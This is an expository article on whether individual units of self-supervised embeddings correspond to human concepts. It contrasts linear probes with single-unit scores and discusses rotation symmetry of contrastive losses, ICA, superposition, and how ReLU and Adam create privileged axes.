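# Do single units of self-supervised embeddings match human concepts, or only combinations of units?

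## What a linear probe shows and what a single unit shows

Self-supervised learning trains a neural network on unlabelled data, using a task whose answers come from the data itself, such as restoring a missing word. The trained network turns each image, sentence or sound into an embedding, a general-purpose code in the form of a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands long. According to *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023), the main advantage is that one embedding serves many later tasks, whereas a network that learns from labels usually learns a single task fixed in advance.

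Self-supervised training uses no human labels, yet people can often find human concepts in the resulting embedding. It is less clear whether a concept has its own number in the embedding or exists only as a pattern across many numbers. Researchers study this question using linear probes and scores for single units, two kinds of measurement that are easy to confuse.

### Training without labels

Many self-supervised methods for images crop a photograph twice at random, distort the colours of each crop, and train the network to give both crops similar embeddings. On its own, this goal allows a useless solution called collapse, in which every image gets the same embedding. The methods differ mainly in how they prevent collapse.

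Contrastive methods prevent it by comparison with other images. The best-known one is SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. A batch of N images gives 2N views. For a view i with partner j, the loss is

−log [ exp(s(i,j)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(i,k)/τ) ],

where s is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, τ is a constant called the temperature, and the sum runs over every view k in the batch except i itself. The loss falls as the partner becomes more similar to view i than the other 2(N − 1) views are. It depends on the embeddings only through their similarities, which stay the same if all embeddings rotate together.

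*Lifelong Representations*, a survey by Masip, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues (2026), describes several non-contrastive methods, which need no comparison images. In BYOL and SimSiam, one branch of the network predicts the output of another, and the training signal flows through only one branch. Barlow Twins and VICReg penalise correlation between the numbers in the embedding to keep them from duplicating one another. SwAV assigns two views of an image to learned clusters and predicts one view's cluster from the other view.

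Another family of methods hides part of the input. A masked autoencoder receives some patches of an image and reconstructs the rest. Language models restore masked words or predict the next one. *A Survey on Self-supervised Learning* (Gui, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports a general description by the computer scientist Yann LeCun that covers all of these: predict any hidden part of the input from the rest.

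Two-view networks usually have two parts. The encoder f turns an input x into h = f(x), which has 2,048 numbers in the standard SimCLR model. A small network on top, the projector g, turns h into a shorter list g(h), with 128 numbers, and the loss applies to g(h). After training, engineers typically discard the projector and keep h. *Radial Basis Function Networks as Projection Heads in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) calls this wasteful but confirms that it is normal practice. Chen and colleagues found that linear classifiers did more than 10% better on h than on g(h), which is a good reason to keep h. The projector had also lost information. A small classifier could tell which way up an image was in 67.6% of cases from h, but in only 25.6% from g(h), where guessing gives 25%.

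A statement about single numbers in an embedding may hold for one layer but not the next. In *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, Manna, Mandal and colleagues (2026) found that the numbers in SimCLR's projector output were close to uncorrelated with one another, but that this property carried over only partially to the encoder output.

### Units, directions and rotations

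A unit is one coordinate of an embedding or hidden layer, such as the 17th number in h. Papers also call it a neuron, a dimension or a feature. In a convolutional layer, a unit is a channel, which has a value at every position in the image. A direction is a weighted sum of units, w·z = w₁z₁ + … + wₖzₖ, for weights w and an embedding z from the layer under study. A unit is therefore a direction with only one non-zero weight. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses "unit" more broadly, to include directions.

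A concept is a property that people can name and label, such as "striped", "dog" or "plural". The native axes are the coordinate axes of the embedding as the trained model outputs it, with one axis per unit. Rotating the embedding means multiplying it by an orthogonal matrix R, one for which RᵀR = I. A rotation preserves every distance and angle between embeddings and changes only their coordinates.

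### What a probe measures

A linear probe is a linear classifier that predicts a concept from all units together. Alain and Bengio (2016) named the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They freeze the network, take the values h of some layer, and fit softmax(Wh + b) to the labels, where the matrix W and the vector b are the probe's parameters. They compare probes to thermometers because training a probe does not change the network. The procedure has hardly changed since. For recent vision models, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) saves the embeddings to disk and runs a logistic regression on them.

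Laina, Asano and Vedaldi (2022) note in *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing* that probing has become the standard way to evaluate self-supervised models. Models score well on this test. A probe on the largest SimCLR model sorted ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes with 76.5% accuracy, matching a standard ResNet-50 trained with labels from the start. *DINOv3* (2025) reports an average of 93.0% over twelve smaller datasets, including 99.7% on flower species.

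A high probe score on new examples shows that some direction in the embedding separates examples with the concept from those without it. How much more it shows depends on the controls. Alain and Bengio put probes on an untrained network and found that its random layers alone cut the error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%, so good accuracy doesn't prove that training put the concept there. In language models, a probe can also succeed by memorising individual words. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual safeguard, a control task in which each word gets a random label. A high score on the concept reveals little if the probe also does well on the control task. The same paper distinguishes whether a concept can be decoded from whether the model uses it. To test whether a model relies on a concept, Elazar and colleagues removed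 the directions that a probe had found and measured how the model's behaviour changed.

Low scores can also mislead. Laina and colleagues draw four tidy clusters in a plane, one for each combination of two colours and two shapes, arranged so that no straight line divides the colours. A linear probe for colour then scores 50%, which is chance, even though each cluster contains a single colour.

### What a unit score measures

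A unit score measures how well one coordinate tracks one concept. The simplest is the correlation between the unit's values and a label that is 1 where the concept is present and 0 elsewhere. Another is the AUROC, the probability that a random example with the concept gets a higher value than a random one without it, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means some threshold on the unit separates the two groups completely.

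For images with outlined regions, researchers often measure how well a unit matches a concept by overlap, or intersection over union (IoU). In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) assembled a dataset with 1,197 labelled concepts, from colours to kinds of scene. For each convolutional unit, they found the threshold that its activation exceeded at 0.5% of image positions. They then enlarged the unit's activation map to the size of the labelled image and marked the region above the threshold. The IoU is the area shared by the marked and labelled regions, divided by the total area they cover, with both areas summed over the dataset. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if its IoU exceeded 0.04, a lenient cutoff.

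Work on contrastive embeddings often takes the examples that activate a unit and measures what share belong to their most common class. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-negative Contrastive Learning*, call this class consistency. *Bayesian Gated Non-Negative Contrastive Learning* (2026) gives the formula, which counts unit j as active on example x if |zⱼ(x)| exceeds 0.00001. A unit that is non-zero on every example scores the frequency of the most common class, whatever its values are. With ten equally common classes, that is 10%. Wang and colleagues observed that almost all values in SimCLR embeddings are non-zero, so a low consistency there may reflect a lack of zeros as much as a mixture of meanings.

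These scores can support different conclusions about the same unit. Oikarinen and colleagues imagine a unit that is active on pets, and pictures of six animals: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The share of activating pictures that fit the label is 100% for both "pet" and "animal", so this score does not distinguish the right label from one that is far too broad. IoU does, because it is 1 for "pet" and 0.5 for "animal". They tested 18 scores for such failures on real units by either deleting half of a concept's labels at random or adding as many false labels as there were true ones. Either change should lower any sensible score. Correlation and IoU fell for well over 90% of units in both tests. The share of activating examples that fit the label never fell when false labels were added. AUROC, in the sense given above, fell for only 53% of units when half the labels were missing.

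For a rare concept, a label that is much too narrow can still have a near-perfect AUROC. Suppose a unit is 1 on every cat and 0 on everything else, cats make up 1% of the images, and half of them are black. For the label "black cat", the unit's IoU is only 0.5, but its AUROC is 0.997, because cats of other colors make up only about 0.5% of the images that don't show a black cat.

IoU also has critics. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) examines a unit whose best labels by IoU included "nursery", "cradle" and "attic", although images of these look little alike. "Ocean" had an IoU of 0 for that unit, even though ocean scenes were among the images that activated it most. Oikarinen and colleagues tested the scores on units whose true concept they knew. Correlation was best at picking out the right labels, with 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.81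 for IoU, 0.76 for AUROC and 0.67 for the share of activating examples. Correlation is the safest of the four, and a match that appears under only one score is suspect.

### Why the two measurements can come apart

Take a probe with weights w on an embedding z, and rotate the embedding by R. Since RᵀR = I,

w·z = wᵀz = wᵀRᵀRz = (Rw)·(Rz).

Rotating an embedding and a linear probe's weights together leaves the probe's output unchanged for every input. Fitting a probe searches over all possible weights, so the best attainable accuracy is the same before and after the rotation. The usual penalty on the squared size of the weights doesn't change this, because rotation preserves the length of the weight vector. However, a penalty that favours few non-zero weights, as in sparse probes, does break the equality. Zhou and colleagues saw a similar result with a scene classifier. Retraining its upper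 layers gave 51.9% accuracy on the original lower layers and 51.7% on a randomly rotated version.

Rotating an embedding can change its unit scores because, unlike a probe, a unit score has no weights that can adjust to the rotation. Unit j of the rotated embedding is rⱼ·z, where rⱼ is row j of R, so its score depends on the direction rⱼ in the original embedding. Suppose an encoder outputs 2,048 uncorrelated units of equal variance, and one of them matches a concept exactly. Some rotation spreads that unit evenly over all 2,048 new units. Each new unit then has a correlation of only 1/√2048, about 0.02, with the concept, while a probe still decodes the concept without error.

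A two-unit example can be checked by hand. Four images are red and round, red only, round only, and neither. Their embeddings are (1,1), (1,0), (0,1) and (0,0), so unit 1 encodes redness and unit 2 encodes roundness. A 45-degree rotation sends them to (0, 1.41), (0.71, 0.71), (−0.71, 0.71) and (0, 0). On the new unit 1, the red round image has the value 0, the same as the image that is neither. No threshold can separate those two, and the best one gets three of the four images right. The AUROC is 3.5/4 = 0.875, because the red image has the higher value in three of the four pairs of a red and a non-red image and ties in the other. A linear probe that weights both new units by 0.71 recovers the original redness values of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The table gives every score for "red", with IoU counted over images instead of pixels.

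| | Best accuracy | AUROC | Correlation | Best IoU | Share of active images that are red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1, native axes | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Unit 1 after rotation | 75% | 0.875 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 50% |
| Unit 2 after rotation | 75% | 0.875 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 67% |
| Probe, before or after | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Whenever a linear probe decodes a concept, some rotation of the embedding aligns the probe's direction with an axis. A researcher who chooses the axes after seeing the labels can therefore always produce a single unit that decodes the concept. Such a unit is informative only if the axes were fixed beforehand, which is why researchers pay so much attention to the native axes.

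### Three claims that need separate evidence

"The model has learned the concept of a dog" can mean at least three things. The first is that the concept can be decoded from the embedding, which a probe with proper controls is enough to show. The second is that one particular unit tracks the concept, which requires a unit score to show. The third is that this unit tracks dogs and nothing unrelated to dogs. Researchers call such a unit monosemantic, and a unit that responds to several unrelated concepts polysemantic.

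If a unit tracks a concept, a linear probe can decode that concept by putting all its weight on that unit. The reverse does not hold. In the table, red is perfectly decodable after the rotation, although neither unit tracks it well. A unit that tracks one concept may also track others. The rotated unit 2 has an AUROC of 0.875 for both "red" and "round", so a researcher who tested only colours would call it a fairly good red unit. Trained networks contain much stranger mixtures. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a neuron, from work by Dreyer and colleagues, that fired for clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks.

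Exclusive tracking is the hardest of the three to establish, because it requires scoring the unit against everything else it might respond to. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that one unit may detect several concepts, but they keep only the top-ranked label. Their count of detectors is evidence that units track concepts, but it doesn't show what else those units respond to. Even a complete list of scores covers only the concepts that were labeled. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) measures a neuron's saliency for a concept separately from its selectivity. Finding that a model's own axes differ measurably from rotated ones doesn't establish exclusive tracking either. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) points out that an axis can be privileged in this sense without being monosemantic.

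*Probing the Probes* (2025) reviews conflicting research on whether single units of trained embeddings match concepts. One view, which *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) states in its general form, is that concepts correspond to linear combinations of neurons, and a single unit need not mean anything on its own. Zhou and colleagues take the opposite view, that training settles on axes that line up with concepts, so many units are meaningful on their own. Wang and colleagues hold that the axes of a contrastive model are arbitrary unless the embedding is given the right constraints, such as a ban on negative values, which make single units meaningful.

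## The view that concepts lie in directions, not in units

In the early 2010s, researchers usually studied a unit by collecting the images that activated it most and looking for what those images had in common. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (*Intriguing properties of neural networks*, 2013) applied the same procedure to random directions. They ranked held-out images by the i-th coordinate of a layer's output φ(x) to study unit i, and by v·φ(x) to study a random direction v.

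Szegedy and colleagues found that the images that scored highest along random directions looked as coherent as the images that most strongly activated single units. In a network for handwritten digits, the top images for one unit shared a round lower stroke, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. They found the same in AlexNet, a classifier of ImageNet photographs, and concluded that the information about meaning is in the space as a whole, not in its separate units.

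This evidence is weak by later standards. The team judged the images by eye and computed no unit scores, so they could have missed a moderate advantage for the units. They also acknowledged that a unit's top images show little about how it responds to everything else. Both networks had learned from labels, too. However, the team remarked that word embeddings, which come from unlabelled text, are stable only up to a rotation, so their single units probably carry no meaning. That remark has become the main argument for the directions view of self-supervised models.

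### Why rotation leaves the loss unchanged

Wang and colleagues state the argument as a theorem about contrastive learning, which applies when the loss depends on the embeddings only through their inner products or distances. A rotation R preserves both; for inner products, (Rz)·(Rz′) = zᵀRᵀRz′ = z·z′. A network f and its rotated version Rf therefore have the same loss, so if f minimises the loss, Rf does too, for every R. In the earlier example with red and round images, the inner product of the red round image and the red one is 1 before and after the 45-degree rotation, although the "red" unit no longer matches the concept red after it.

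The theorem covers SimCLR's loss, the related InfoNCE loss and most other contrastive losses. If nothing else in training favours particular axes, the native axes are no better than randomly chosen ones. For example, an embedding might have 2,048 uncorrelated units of equal variance and a concept that corresponds exactly to one direction. If the axes point at random relative to that direction, the unit that best matches the concept will have a correlation of only about 0.08 with it.

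The theorem applies to the layer that enters the loss, which in SimCLR is the projector output. Engineers instead keep the encoder output h, which requires another form of the argument. The projector begins with a linear layer, Wh + b, which can absorb a rotation of h just as a linear probe can. If h becomes Rh and W becomes WRᵀ, the loss stays the same. The last hidden layer of a language model is similar, because a linear map turns it into scores for the next word.

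A linear layer can undo any invertible linear transformation of its input, not only a rotation. For any invertible matrix A, replacing the encoder output h with Ah and the layer's weights W with WA⁻¹ leaves the result unchanged. The loss therefore constrains the axes of the encoder output even less than those of the projector output. Weight decay, the usual penalty on squared weights, can differ between W and WA⁻¹ but is the same for W and WRᵀ, where R is a rotation.

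### Decorrelated and Gaussian embeddings

Some non-contrastive losses refer to individual units, which might seem to give the units a special status. Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Barlow Twins*, compute the correlation Cᵢⱼ between unit i on one view of each image and unit j on the other view. Their loss is

Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Cᵢⱼ²,

with λ = 0.005. The first part makes each unit agree with itself across views, and the second keeps different units uncorrelated. The loss reaches zero when C is the identity matrix I. With the units scaled to equal variance, a rotation turns C into RCRᵀ, and RIRᵀ = I. Any rotation of a perfect solution is therefore another perfect solution. VICReg also aims for an identity covariance, which stays the identity under rotation for the same reason.

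The Barlow Twins loss does depend on the axes when it is above zero. For example, if two uncorrelated units have equal variance, and one agrees perfectly across views (C₁₁ = 1) while the other agrees only partly (C₂₂ = 0.5), the loss is 0.25. After a 45-degree rotation, both diagonal entries are 0.75 and the off-diagonal entries have size 0.25, so the loss is 0.125 + 0.005 × 0.125, or about 0.126. Because off-diagonal errors have a weight of only 0.005, the loss is lower when the reliable unit is mixed with the unreliable one than when they are kept separate.

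Low correlation between units is poor evidence that each has its own meaning. If a and b are independent concepts of equal variance, the units (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 are uncorrelated, yet both mix the two concepts.

*LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) trains embeddings to follow an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread in every direction. Balestriero and LeCun argue that this distribution minimises the expected error on later tasks when nobody knows those tasks in advance. Its density at an embedding z is proportional to exp(−‖z‖²/2), which depends only on the length of z, so the distribution has no special axes. Training projects the embeddings onto random directions and compares each projection with a standard Gaussian.

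*LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (Das and Chaudhari, 2026) shows that real LeJEPA embeddings miss the isotropic Gaussian target. Das and Chaudhari constructed batches of 256 embeddings that filled only 32 of 64 dimensions, and 90% of them passed LeJEPA's test for isotropy. In trained models, ambiguous images tended to have shorter embeddings, whereas length and direction are independent in an isotropic Gaussian.

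This failure doesn't make the units special, because the stretched directions need not line up with the axes. Das and Chaudhari's replacement for the test uses only the lengths of embeddings and the angles between them, so rotation doesn't affect it either. A model trained with it matched the final ImageNet accuracy of LeJEPA and its variants in 4.7 times fewer epochs.

### What identifiability theory can recover

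Identifiability theory is the study of when training must recover the hidden factors that produced the data, such as an object's position and colour. Let u be the list of true factors and z the embedding. In the strongest result, each unit equals one factor, apart from the order of the units and their signs. A weaker result is that z = Qu, where Q is an unknown rotation, possibly with a reflection. An even weaker result is that z = Au for some invertible matrix A. In all three cases, a linear regression on all units recovers every factor, but only the strongest result guarantees that each factor has its own unit.

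None of this comes free. Reizinger and colleagues note in *Position* (2025) that recovery is impossible without further assumptions when a nonlinear process turns the factors into data. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, assume independent Gaussian factors. The second view of an input has the factors

u′ = ρu + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how similar the views are. An unknown nonlinear process turns u into the observed data. Klindt and colleagues prove that the LeJEPA loss is at its minimum exactly when z = Qu.

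The proof splits each unit, as a function of the factors, into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. The part of degree d has a correlation of ρᵈ between the two views. Since ρ is less than 1, the linear part has the highest correlation, and any nonlinear part raises the loss. The identity covariance then forces the linear map Q to be orthogonal. The proof does not determine Q any further, so each unit is in general a mixture of all the factors.

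In simulations, Klindt and colleagues used linear regression on all units of an embedding to predict up to 2,048 true factors. For embeddings trained with the LeJEPA or VICReg regulariser, R² was above 0.999, where 1 is perfect. Because the regression combines units, a high R², like a high probe score, doesn't show that any single unit tracks a factor.

The guarantee also weakens when its assumptions don't hold. For images of a simulated robot arm, the match between the embedding and the true joint angles reached an R² of 0.95 when the researchers sampled the arm's positions as the theory requires. When the images came from a trained controller's movements, the overall R² was at most 0.5.

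According to *SplitJEPA* (2026), even after such recovery, a rotation can mix the factors that two views share with the factors that differ between them. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the practical problem with a household robot that must slide a cup while leaving a knife in place. If one unit mixes the positions of both objects, changing that unit moves both in the robot's model of the scene.

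### Finding better axes after training

If training leaves the axes arbitrary, a researcher can try to choose better ones afterwards. Independent component analysis (ICA) does this without labels. It first whitens the embeddings, making the units uncorrelated and equal in variance, and then searches for the rotation that makes them as statistically independent as possible. This search relies on the tendency of mixtures of independent non-Gaussian factors to look more Gaussian than the factors themselves.

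In *Identifiability and recoverability in self-supervised models* (ICLR 2026; preprint titled *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, 2026), Nelson, Fumero and colleagues distinguish whether two training runs give the same embedding from whether that embedding matches the true factors. For masked autoencoders and several other kinds of model, they prove that the embeddings of two ideal runs differ by little more than a rotation, provided the part of the network after the embedding doesn't distort distances too much. They also prove that independent component analysis (ICA) can then reduce the ambiguity to the order and signs of the units.

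Nelson and colleagues tested this on real models by aligning pairs of independently trained networks. They measured the remaining error as a share of the largest distance between two embeddings. For two copies of the language model Pythia-160M, the error was 0.219 after matching units one to one and 0.150 after the best rotation. Running ICA on both models before matching units reduced the matching error to 0.202, which closed a quarter of the gap between matching and rotation. For masked autoencoders, ICA closed nearly 60% of the corresponding gap.

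The gap somewhat overstates the case for rotation. One-to-one matching is a special case of rotation with reflections, and the team measured the error on the same data they used to fit the alignment, so the best rotation could not have done worse than one-to-one matching.

Nelson and colleagues measured modularity, the degree to which each unit encodes only one factor, in simple autoencoders on four image datasets whose true factors are known. ICA raised average modularity from 0.39 to 0.65, compared with 0.59 for the best specialised method. On the one dataset of real photographs, which show a robot arm, modularity rose only from 0.42 to 0.44.

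The most practical test used OpenPhenom, a masked autoencoder for microscope images of cells. The classifier, a set of decision trees, used a cell's embedding to detect whether scientists had disrupted a particular gene. It was tested on experimental plates that were not in its training data. A decision tree splits on one unit at a time, so its accuracy depends on the axes, while a linear probe's does not. The table gives the classifiers' AUROC for each gene.

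| Gene | Original units | Whitened | Whitened, then ICA | Whitened, then random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CYP11B1 | 0.663 | 0.692 | 0.709 | 0.678 |
| EIF3H | 0.682 | 0.724 | 0.749 | 0.725 |
| HCK | 0.670 | 0.693 | 0.711 | 0.668 |
| MTOR | 0.663 | 0.690 | 0.705 | 0.679 |
| PLK1 | 0.803 | 0.811 | 0.815 | 0.792 |
| SRC | 0.660 | 0.694 | 0.706 | 0.676 |

The ICA axes did better than the original units for all six genes. Even randomly rotated axes did better for four of them, although whitening had also rescaled the embedding, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of rotation. These results support the view that a model's own units are not the best place to look for concepts. They also count against the strong claim of 2013 that all directions are equally meaningful, because the ICA axes beat random ones by 0.02 to 0.04 for every gene.

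ICA cannot help if the embedding is exactly an isotropic Gaussian. As Zheng and colleagues explain, rotating such a distribution leaves it unchanged, so no criterion based on the distribution can detect the rotation. They instead use information from outside the distribution about which parts of the observed data change when each factor changes. If position affects some pixels and colour affects others, a unit that mixes the two affects both sets. Their method, DSReg, searches for the rotation in which the units affect the fewest observed variables in total. They prove that it recovers the individual factors if no two factors affect exactly the same variables and the effects do not cancel. Like ICA, it works on an already trained model and finds directions in the original embedding.

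### More concepts than units

When a rotation mixes concepts across units, another rotation can undo it and give each concept its own unit. Superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has units, is harder to undo. Elhage and colleagues, who studied it in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), treat the features in a network as directions, partly because of word embeddings in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

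A layer with k units can hold only k directions that are perpendicular to one another, but many more that are nearly perpendicular. Concepts that rarely occur together can share this space with little confusion. For example, three concepts can fit into two units if A, B and C have the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which lie 120 degrees apart. When only A is present, the embedding is (1, 0). Its inner product is 1 with A's direction and −0.5 with each of the others, so a threshold at zero gives the right answer for all three. When A and B are both present, the inner products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the threshold still gives the right answers. When all three are present, their directions cancel out and the method fails.

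Neither unit in this example matches a single concept. Unit 1 is positive for A and negative for B and C, while unit 2 is positive for B and negative for C. Rotation can't give each concept its own axis, because there are three separate directions and only two axes. ICA has the same limit, because it returns no more axes than there are units.

SimCLR's projector output has 128 units, so it cannot have a separate unit for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The encoder output has 2,048 units, which is enough for those classes or for the 1,197 concepts in the dataset of Zhou and colleagues. The case for superposition in that layer depends on the assumption that the model represents many more concepts than people have listed.

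Researchers who expect superposition often train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the embeddings. An SAE turns an embedding h into a much longer list a = ReLU(Eh + b), where ReLU sets negative values to zero, and then reconstructs the embedding as ĥ = Da + c. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to reduce

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σⱼ |aⱼ|.

The second term keeps most entries of a at zero. Each column of D is a direction in the embedding, and D can have far more columns than the embedding has units. Each entry of a is meant to correspond to one concept, but sparsity alone does not guarantee this, so SAEs need their own baselines.

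### Naming single units and pairs of units

In *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations*, Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023) tried to label the units in the encoder outputs of SimCLR, DINO and other self-supervised image models with words. Their method, FALCON, takes the ImageNet images that activate a unit most and crops each to the region responsible. It then uses CLIP, a model that places images and text in a shared space, to find the five captions, out of 400 million, that best fit each crop. Finally, it scores the words in these captions by how well they fit the crops as a group.

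The method then discards words that are too general. It finds images whose embeddings are similar to those of the top images but have a low value for the unit, and removes any word that also describes these comparison images. For one unit, the top images showed komondors, dogs with long corded coats. The words "white" and "dog" also described the comparison images, so the method removed them and kept "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" and "corded".

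Paid raters accepted 95% of FALCON's top-ranked words and 84% of all its words, with six words per unit. In a second study of 115 units, raters preferred FALCON's description to those of two earlier methods 86% of the time. These ratings show that the words suit the images, but not how many units people could name, because the raters saw only units that the team had chosen to describe.

Kalibhat and colleagues state in their abstract that single units can explain less than 20% of the representation space. They based this figure on a count of strongly activated units, not interpretable ones. They scaled every embedding to length 1, set a threshold 16 standard deviations above the mean of all values, and counted the units that exceeded it on more than ten images. The share was 26% for BYOL, 22% for SimCLR, 18% for MoCo, 17% for DINO, 8% for SimSiam and 6% for SwAV. For a ResNet-50 trained with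 labels, it was 0.7%, or about 14 of its 2,048 units.

This threshold is very demanding. For SimCLR it is 0.34, so a single unit must account for more than a tenth of the embedding's squared length, and at most eight units can do so on any one image. A unit with slightly higher values on every animal image than on any other image would have a perfect AUROC for "animal" but could still miss the threshold. Reaching the threshold doesn't prove that a unit has a clear meaning either. DINO's unit 188 reached it, but its top images included both mushrooms and water towers. Kalibhat and colleagues report that images above a looser threshold had little in common, which is evidence against single units, though it rests on inspecting examples.

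Pairs of units were easier to name than single units. In DINO, unit 763 was high for fly agaric mushrooms and for underwater corals, and unit 1927 was high for rockets and for morels. Images on which both were high showed only morels. Images on which units 763 and 1007 were both high showed coral reefs. To find such combinations automatically, the researchers grouped images that had exactly the same set of units above the threshold. They called a group interpretable if its images were similar enough according to CLIP. SimCLR had 293 interpretable groups and SwAV had 182, but these totals count single units together with pairs.

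Part of this result has a simpler explanation. Requiring two units to be high selects a subset of each unit's top images, and a smaller subset will often look more uniform whatever the units represent. The study does not include a comparison with pairs of random directions, which would show how much of the improvement is due to the units. Requiring both units to be high also differs from measuring a direction, since a weighted sum of units can be large because of one unit alone. The study is therefore better evidence that single units are too coarse than that concepts are linear directions.

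Another of its experiments gives some evidence against the idea that axes are arbitrary. Kalibhat and colleagues fitted a linear map between the encoder outputs of MoCo and SimCLR and kept only its largest weights. If the two sets of axes were randomly oriented relative to each other, each SimCLR unit should correspond to a mixture of all MoCo units, each with a small weight. In the seven examples shown, each SimCLR unit had large weights on only one to three MoCo units, whose top images fitted the same description. Seven chosen examples are too few to settle whether axes are arbitrary, and the matches were not clean. For example, MoCo's unit 139 matched both the komondor unit and a pineapple unit.

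### A symmetric loss in an asymmetric network

Patterns like this are possible because the theorem of Wang and colleagues covers only "unconstrained" losses. It assumes that a network that can produce f can also produce Rf. This holds for a final linear layer, whose weights can be rotated, but generally not for a layer that ends in ReLU, because its outputs are never negative and most rotations would make some of them negative. Kuang, Dagade and colleagues (2026), in *Rectified LpJEPA*, make a similar observation about target distributions. A weighted sum of Gaussian units is again Gaussian, but this fails once ReLU has removed the negative values.

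Even when f and Rf are both available and have the same loss, the optimiser can influence which one training reaches. The widely used optimiser Adam adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so its path depends on the axes in which the engineer wrote the network. Rotation symmetry removes one reason to expect meaningful units, but the architecture or the optimiser may provide another. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites evidence that one of them does, because units in image networks matched human concepts more closely than random directions did.

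## The view that units are meaningful as they stand

Researchers call a set of axes a privileged basis if rotating away from them changes something measurable. Activation functions such as ReLU and optimisers such as Adam can create one, because they treat each unit or weight separately. The case for meaningful units needs evidence that the axes are privileged and that they match human concepts.

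### Why ReLU and rotation do not commute

Because ReLU zeroes negative coordinates, its effect depends on the axes. In the earlier example, the round image has the embedding (0, 1). ReLU leaves it unchanged, and the same 45-degree rotation then turns it into (−0.71, 0.71). If the rotation comes first, ReLU changes (−0.71, 0.71) to (0, 0.71).

A later linear layer can undo a rotation, but it cannot undo ReLU's setting of negative values to zero. After rotation and then ReLU, the red round image is at (0, 1.41), the red one at (0.71, 0.71), the round one at (0, 0.71) and the one that is neither at (0, 0). No linear layer can turn these back into the redness values 1, 1, 0 and 0. The layer's constant must be zero to give 0 for the image at (0, 0), and its weight on unit 2 must then be zero to give 0 for the round image. The red round image has a value only on unit 2, so it would get 0 instead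 of 1.

### Moving the special axes

Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tested whether activation functions really determine where embeddings cluster. The usual tanh function squashes each coordinate to between −1 and 1. Bird built a version that acts along other perpendicular directions b₁, …, bₙ:

σ(x) = Σᵢ tanh(x·bᵢ) bᵢ.

Embeddings should still cluster around the native axes if those axes are special in themselves, but the clusters should move to the new directions if the activation function makes axes special.

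The networks were small autoencoders, trained without labels to compress and reconstruct handwritten digits or small photographs. To remove other possible causes, Bird trained them with gradient descent instead of Adam, drew the starting weights from a normal distribution, and left out normalisation and weight penalties. In the main experiment, no activation function came before the layer under study, so tanh could not have shaped the embeddings just by squashing them.

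Bird looked for clusters by sweeping a cone through the plane of two axes and measuring the share of embeddings inside it. The cone usually extended about 26 degrees on each side of its centre. After training, the share rose and fell with the new directions, and in some planes the swing covered about 90% of the images. Untrained networks did not show this pattern. Neither did random axes or the native ones, apart from one small peak.

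This is good causal evidence about small networks, but embeddings do not always gather along special axes. When Bird used an activation function with n + 1 evenly spread directions in n dimensions, the small networks' embeddings gathered between those directions. An activation function can therefore favour combinations of units as well as single ones.

The evidence that single units match concepts is weaker. In a network for photographs, one hand-picked unit was negative for ships and aeroplanes and positive for frogs, horses and deer. Bird interpreted this as a contrast between sky and water on one side and woodland on the other. Another unit was positive for dogs, frogs and cats, and Bird suggested that it detects eyes and may also respond to car headlights. These interpretations are subjective, and some other units varied little between categories.

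### How Adam depends on the axes

Gradient descent moves the weights against the gradient, so rotating the weights rotates each step in the same way. Adam divides each weight's step by a running measure of that weight's past gradients. On the first step, this moves every weight by about the same amount, whatever the size of its gradient.

With a step size of 1 and signs ignored, Adam turns a gradient of (3, 1) into the step (1, 1), which a 45-degree rotation turns into (0, 1.41). Rotating the gradient first gives (1.41, 2.83), from which Adam again takes the step (1, 1), so the two orders lead in different directions. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) attributes this to Adam squaring gradients one coordinate at a time. The mismatch arises under a general rotation, but not when coordinates are only reordered or their signs flipped.

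Singh showed the effect in transformers, the networks behind most language models. A transformer's attention scores depend on two weight matrices only through their product, so rotating both together doesn't change the model's output. Singh trained copies that differed only by such rotations. Gradient descent kept them equivalent, but Adam separated them at the first step, and by the end of training their products differed by 56%. A version of Adam with one shared scale for all weights kept the copies together, which suggests that Adam's separate scale for each weight causes the effect. The experiment shows that Adam responds to the axes, but it doesn't show that Adam lines them up with concepts.

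*Do Words Matter?* (2026) notes that drawing each starting weight from a uniform distribution also introduces a slight dependence on the axes.

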